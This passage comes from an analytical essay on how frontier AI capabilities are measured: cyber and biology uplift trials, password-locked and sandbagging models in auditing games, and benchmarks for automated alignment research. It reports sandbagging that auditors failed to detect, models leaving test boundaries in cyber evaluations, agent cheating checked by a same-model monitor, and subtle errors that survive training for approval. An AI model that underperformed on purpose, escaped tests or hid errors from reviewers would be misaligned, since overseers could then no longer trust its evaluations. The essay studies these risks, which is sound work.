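The multiplication proves that Weis, Claude, idle graphics processors and existing factoring software could together factor the number, but it doesn't show how much Claude contributed. Two records in 16 days after six years without one suggest that AI help mattered, but measuring its effect properly would require a comparison with similar researchers working without it. Failure would be even harder to interpret. Ivezic explains that RSA-2048, a much larger number, is still out of reach for ordinary computers. A model's failure to factor it would reflect the limits of known algorithms and available computing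 power, and would show little about the model's skill.

Developers' own cyber evaluations rely on similar checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations, including one based on Firefox 147. When a model finds a new flaw in real software, there is no answer key, but the software's maintainers can confirm the flaw by reproducing it. A rejection is weaker evidence than a confirmation, because maintainers can misjudge a real flaw.

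A program that checks for a flag doesn't record whether the model stayed inside the test. After disclosing incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Automatic checks can also overstate how useful a model's work is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had AI agents attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, then compared test results with human review. The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault (METR, 2025): missing core functions, inadequate tests, missing documentation, formatting problems and other problems with code quality. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates that the 15 submissions reviewed would need 42 minutes of repair on average. Those that passed every human-written test would still need 26 minutes on average, and each would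 need at least 15 minutes.

A larger follow-up in March 2026 used SWE-bench, a popular set of programming tasks scored by tests. LeadDev reports that maintainers would have rejected between half and two thirds of the submissions that passed the tests, depending on the model. METR (2026) cautions that this doesn't show a fixed limit on the models' ability. Better prompting might solve many of the problems, and the models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

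The gap matters less for attacks, because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) may need to work only once, while a maintainer also cares whether code is documented and easy to change. The same kind of automatic check can therefore overstate a model's value as a software engineer and still be a good measure of its ability to break into a particular system.

### Biology and its chain of proxies

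Nobody can test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, so evaluators measure *uplift* instead. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability beyond what other public tools already allow. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Evaluators combine four kinds of evidence, each of which leaves something untested.

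| Evidence | What researchers score | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Answers, against a key | Whether people can get good answers from the model and use them |
| Graded plans | Written plans or protocols, against an expert rubric | Whether the plan would work in a laboratory |
| Laboratory trials | Samples that participants produce | Getting materials, building a laboratory and completing a whole project |
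| Threat models | Experts' estimates of what the other results mean for risk | Whether those estimates are right |

Models do very well on question sets. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could benefit from this knowledge by giving 57 of them problems from eight biology benchmarks. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each of them worked in one condition, usually on one task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

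Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the percentages is closer to 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts who had no AI help.

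Even this large effect probably understates what the models could contribute. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. On one long virology task, access made no clear difference (53.4% with models, 58.2% without). The researchers suspect this was because they gave every participant the most important paper, so nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes that result less reliable.

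### Plans that experts grade

In a plan trial, participants write a plan to carry out an attack or reconstruct a virus, and graders judge it. RAND, a research organisation, published an early plan trial in 2024, in which 15 teams were assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and a 2023 language model. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), and no significant effect in OpenAI's early trial of GPT-4.

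These results are weak evidence that the models gave no help. With eight participants or teams in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. Later trials have often been just as small. In 2025, Anthropic compared groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

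Anthropic ran a similar trial on virology protocols for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports that participants using the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5, which is older still. No one produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 was probably not a worse model than Opus 4.5, so a difference of one error may come more from the participants or the grading than from the model.

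The choice of comparison also affects what a trial can establish. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, another company's model, did. This is a sensible way to measure what releasing Beam would add, but equal results would not show whether the two models give a little help or a lot. Reflection also notes that it did no laboratory validation, so the trial did not test troubleshooting, practical skill or whether the protocols would work.

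Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers are trying to replace some of them with language models. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five grading methods at RAND on essays, responses to harmful requests and two sets of biology tasks. The simplest method, which gave the model the whole rubric in a single prompt, worked best. Its average error relative to the experts' scores was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline automatic graders. In several cases it matched or beat a pilot group of three non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost. More elaborate methods, such as dividing the rubric into weighted criteria, did not consistently help.

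The report uses the experts' scores as ground truth, although it warns that human graders make mistakes, and the sandwiching experiments showed that expert labels can be wrong. A low error therefore means only that the automatic grader agrees with the experts. Three specialists graded every answer in one of the biology sets, so averaging their scores removed some random errors, but a single specialist graded each record in the other. The answers in the first set came from Mistral-7B, a small model. An automatic grader that judges them well may do worse on answers from a stronger model, whose errors can be harder to spot.

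### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

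Staff who didn't know which group each sample came from used laboratory instruments to measure cells, DNA and virus. These measurements are close to exact ground truth, but the researchers still had to decide what counted as success. They lowered the amount of virus required after the study ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a 162% increase. The team had expected success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

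Other measures were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the group with models. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. For these novices and models, a modest benefit is likely and a very large average benefit is unlikely.

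Elicitation may explain part of the gap between scores on the question sets and results in the laboratory. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that novices may be slow to learn how to use AI and that other people may later build tools that make a model more useful. Four new leading models came out during the trial.

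A later analysis found a problem with one of the trial's intermediate measurements. Before participants could assemble DNA by hand, they had to choose the right pieces. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI access who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 then made the correct products, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). Many participants had requested several pieces, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the manual step from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The people who chose correctly may also have been better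 at laboratory work, so 41% could be too high for the whole group.

Requesting the right materials had been a poor proxy for choosing the right ones. Correcting this measure doesn't change the trial's main result, but it changes the explanation. In the transcripts, the AI models had often given wrong advice about choosing materials, a step that involves no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

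### From trial results to a judgement about risk

The laboratory trial tested only whether novices could learn certain tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The METR author thinks that trials with teams of experts are needed but will be harder to run, partly because success is harder to define for new research than for an established protocol.

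Experts also disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Many consider *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people learn by doing, a major barrier to misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Cell culture was easier than Active Site expected, which supports this argument, but very few participants completed the core tasks.

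Someone must then estimate how changes in laboratory success would affect the chance of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. There is no practical way to score that prediction. The forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without in the Active Site trial, far above the actual 5.2% and 6.6%. Their risk estimates moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts, but shared information can produce agreement without making estimates more accurate.

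The asymmetry between success and failure also affects the final judgement. To show that a model could enable an attack, evaluators would need evidence that its users can get through every necessary stage, whereas one stage at which users reliably fail is enough to argue that it could not. The argument for safety therefore looks easier, but it relies on failure, which is weaker evidence than success.

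One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. In an outside review, MCNAIR found that most of the case for that conclusion depended on the model's failure to give experts and non-experts good strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. That failure is reassuring only to the extent that the testers were good at getting help from the model.

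### Planted hidden abilities

Better prompts and tools may not help if a model is deliberately holding back. Evaluators can't measure how often they miss a hidden ability in an ordinary model, because they don't know everything the model can do. Researchers therefore test elicitation on password-locked models, which show an ability only when given a password, as in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

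This works only if the model still has the ability. Suppose a model originally scored 70% on a test and scores 30% after password training. If the password restores the score to 70%, a method that reaches 65% without it has recovered 35 of the 40 missing points. But if the training damaged the model so that it scores only 35% even with the password, there may be little left to recover. A researcher who assumed the model could still score 70% would wrongly treat a result of 35% as a failure of the method.

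*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute guarded against this. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and the other three were benign, although some of those three had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. The password had to raise an underperforming model's score on at least one test by at least ten percentage points, and the increase had to be statistically significant. The password also couldn't give any clue about how to solve the test.

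In an easier practice game, the auditors caught one of two underperforming models. In the main game, they classified only one of five models correctly after 160 person-hours, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so this result is no evidence that the auditors did better than guessing. The game had exact labels and used tests with clear answers, so poor ground truth can't explain the result.

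Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test brought every underperforming model back to full performance. It also raised the scores of some benign models, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. This matters less for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because evaluators want to know the most the model can do. They can train it, retest it and use the higher score, whatever caused the increase.

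The method requires training on correct answers, and training on answers from other tests didn't work. Evaluators can write a correct answer to an exam question, but for a question about a new kind of weapon they may not have one, or may be unwilling to produce it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals, which is another reason to doubt that planted behaviours are realistic. They think sandbagging may also be harder to detect in open-ended tasks, such as writing a plan for experts to grade, which the game did not include.

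## Expert agreement as the standard for judging alignment research

Experts often have only their own judgement to decide whether a piece of alignment research is worth doing or what its results mean, whereas experts who grade a novice's plan for an attack can at least follow a rubric. This becomes a problem when developers want AI agents to do alignment research and need to know how well the agents do it.

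Anthropic published two studies in August 2026 that tested different parts of alignment research. In one, AI agents tried to fix alignment failures that already had benchmarks. In the other, AI models predicted which research proposals experienced researchers preferred, and their predictions were judged only against those preferences.

### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents one failure at a time, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed ways to train a small open model, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and saw how the model scored on three to five benchmarks. They could not train on benchmark questions or copy a stronger model's answers. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated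 how much of the safety gap a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40% overall, because the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 is 0.4. If a method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

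The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, Anthropic reports an average of 85% across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. That comparison favours the agents, because the best human proposal did far better than 20%, and Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of it. The 28 human researchers also had at most eight hours to write an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. The highest of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

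The researchers then tested whether the gains went beyond the benchmarks. For every failure, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also mostly did better than the untrained models in Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and another grades the worst of it from 1 to 10.

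Petri audits also showed how much a benchmark score can overstate an improvement. In three-turn audits, the winning method for prompt injection (a model obeying instructions hidden in a document) lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. The winning method for deception lowered its score only from 7.5 to 5.7, just over a quarter of the way to the best possible score, and a method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well. The deception benchmarks came from MASK, and researchers disagree about whether all the statements it labels as lies are actually lies.

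Using several benchmarks at once was important. When a team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% of the gap on a second, and it worsened results on a third. The check for lost abilities was loose, reliably rejecting only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

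### Building a benchmark from preferences

No benchmark can settle which research project is worth starting, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' preferences as the reference labels. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four of the ten researchers read each set, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team checked a researcher's preference against those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

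| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion alone did not make the two pairs agree more. Agreement rose only among the preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion. The 83% figure comes from very few comparisons, so Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions and found 79% agreement with the same filters.

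For the final benchmark, they kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence in both scores, and limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. For many of these pairs, no researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so the team combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one person had scored both, agreement was 83%.

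The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. Noisy labels probably don't explain why it did worse than people, and may make the gap look smaller than it is. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and researchers make independent errors at the same rate, then agreement of 77% means each researcher picks the better proposal about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. Correcting the model's score for the same label errors raises it to only about 64%. The gap between people and the model would then be 23 points instead of 17.

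Scoring a model by its agreement with researchers fails if the researchers share a mistaken view of what makes a good project, because a model with better judgement would lose points for disagreeing. Agreement among researchers can show that they apply a standard consistently, even if the standard is wrong.

### What the filters remove

The filters remove some disagreements that have little to do with judgement. Of the 129 disagreements that Baig and colleagues classified, 17% arose because someone had misread a proposal and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave, and 21% from different views of a project's importance, difficulty or novelty. A proposal that divides experts for these reasons is less likely to get a confident and extreme score, so the benchmark probably contains fewer of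 the questions on which good judgement is most valuable.

The team also favoured proposals that resembled human-written ones, which they found improved quality but reduced originality. The finished benchmark also relies on few people. Six of the ten researchers supplied all 92 labels, and two of those six supplied 65.

Models often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to, and this caused some of their errors. When the researchers hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question.

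Both people and models may also have had too little time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal. Models usually wrote no more than a few thousand tokens per comparison and had no discussion stage. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but most models gained little from more effort. The benchmark therefore compares quick judgements, and people with a week to investigate might judge differently.

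### What 92 pairs can distinguish

A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 points. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ran from 41% to 60%. The test therefore gives almost no basis for ranking the models, and Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence that it has any skill. Its 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions is stronger evidence, although the researchers singled out that group after seeing the results.

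The 92 pairs also provide less information than 92 separate questions would, because they share proposals, four of which appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without those four, estimated human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. A gap of 8 points on 52 pairs could easily be chance. Even if the pairs were independent, researchers would need nearly 400 per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses, assuming the two models answered separate sets.

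### Other standards for research ideas

Models look much better when they are scored on experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them choose the experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An earlier model, Opus 5, had scored 51% on TASTE. Better labels may explain some of the difference, but TasteVal's models also received feedback from each experiment and never had to decide which problem was worth solving.

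*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the labels. The researchers extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and asked 12 models whether each experiment could properly test its hypothesis. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals labelled weak based on the conference reviewers' scores. The reviewers had seen the finished papers, which could have influenced their scores, so experts judged 327 of the proposals without the results. On those 327, the models' rate of false approvals was 65.3% by the reviewers' labels and 64.8% by the experts'. The models' leniency therefore doesn't seem to depend on which set of labels is used, though both sets are opinions and may share errors.

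The results looked very different when Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 good proposals. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The labels in this test were more certain, but the flaws were also easier to see.

Later events can provide labels too. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with papers published in 2026. The models matched human researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. Whether a paper appeared is a matter of fact, but it is only a proxy for whether the idea was good. A model would lose points for proposing a valuable idea that everyone else had missed.

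### Why errors might go undetected

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a new model is safe, even without trying to sabotage the work. They assume that people must judge what indirect evidence implies about a powerful model, and that this judgement can be systematically wrong. TASTE supports part of this assumption by showing that experts often disagree about research, but agreement among experts would not rule out a bias they all share.

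The rest of the argument concerns why AI-generated errors may be harder to find than human ones.

**Training for approval.** Agents that learn from reviewers' ratings will mostly stop making the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 50 errors and miss 50. If training cuts the obvious errors to 10 but leaves the subtle ones, reviewers catch 14 and miss 46, so the work looks much better to them although almost as many errors go undetected. Bowkis and colleagues add that further training could make the remaining errors harder to spot.

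**Unfamiliar mistakes.** Agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't think to check for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this. The automated weak-to-strong researchers likewise found shortcuts that none of their supervisors had predicted. This premise is weaker for mistakes that agents repeat often, because an unfamiliar mistake may be easy to fix once someone notices it.

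An alignment solution for a much more capable AI might rely on concepts that people don't have, so people might be unable to follow the argument for it. A proof checker could verify such an argument, but only if someone had first stated the claim in formal terms. Current research gives little direct evidence about whether solutions will rely on such concepts, because the question concerns future systems.

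Studies can agree because they share an error. Suppose a new model is unsafe and each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing the problem. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they would all miss the problem if it were false, that chance is at least 10%. Agents with the same weights and training data may share such assumptions more often than a varied group of people would. In the study of ten failures, the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the model that reviewed suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewer confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, but it may have missed tricks that Opus 4.8 tends not to recognise.

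Human scientists have similar problems but usually correct them through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get that chance, because people might discover an error only after deploying a dangerous model. This concern is less serious if failures would first appear in weaker models, where mistakes do less damage.

### How much can measurable work achieve?

The more optimistic view is that AI can do much of alignment research without good judgement. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for giving agents tasks whose results anyone can score, such as auditing games or improving resistance to jailbreaks. Even an untrusted agent could do these tasks, which would give people more time to study threats, design metrics and interpret surprising results.

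The study of ten failures supports this view for known problems. Its agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score in this test, so the result lacks the independent check that the smaller models had.

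Both sides accept that optimising measurable targets will leave some work undone. frmsaul says people must still choose the metrics, and that it is hard to score whether a technique will work on smarter models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can optimise measurable targets, but point out that even routine tests involve judgement about what to look for and how to report it. If measurable tasks took up 80% of researchers' time and AI did them instantly, the research could go five times faster, but its conclusions would still depend on the other 20%.

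Bowkis and colleagues also propose a way to measure part of the risk. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. As with planted behaviours, the first team could count the errors the second team missed and see which review methods caught the most.
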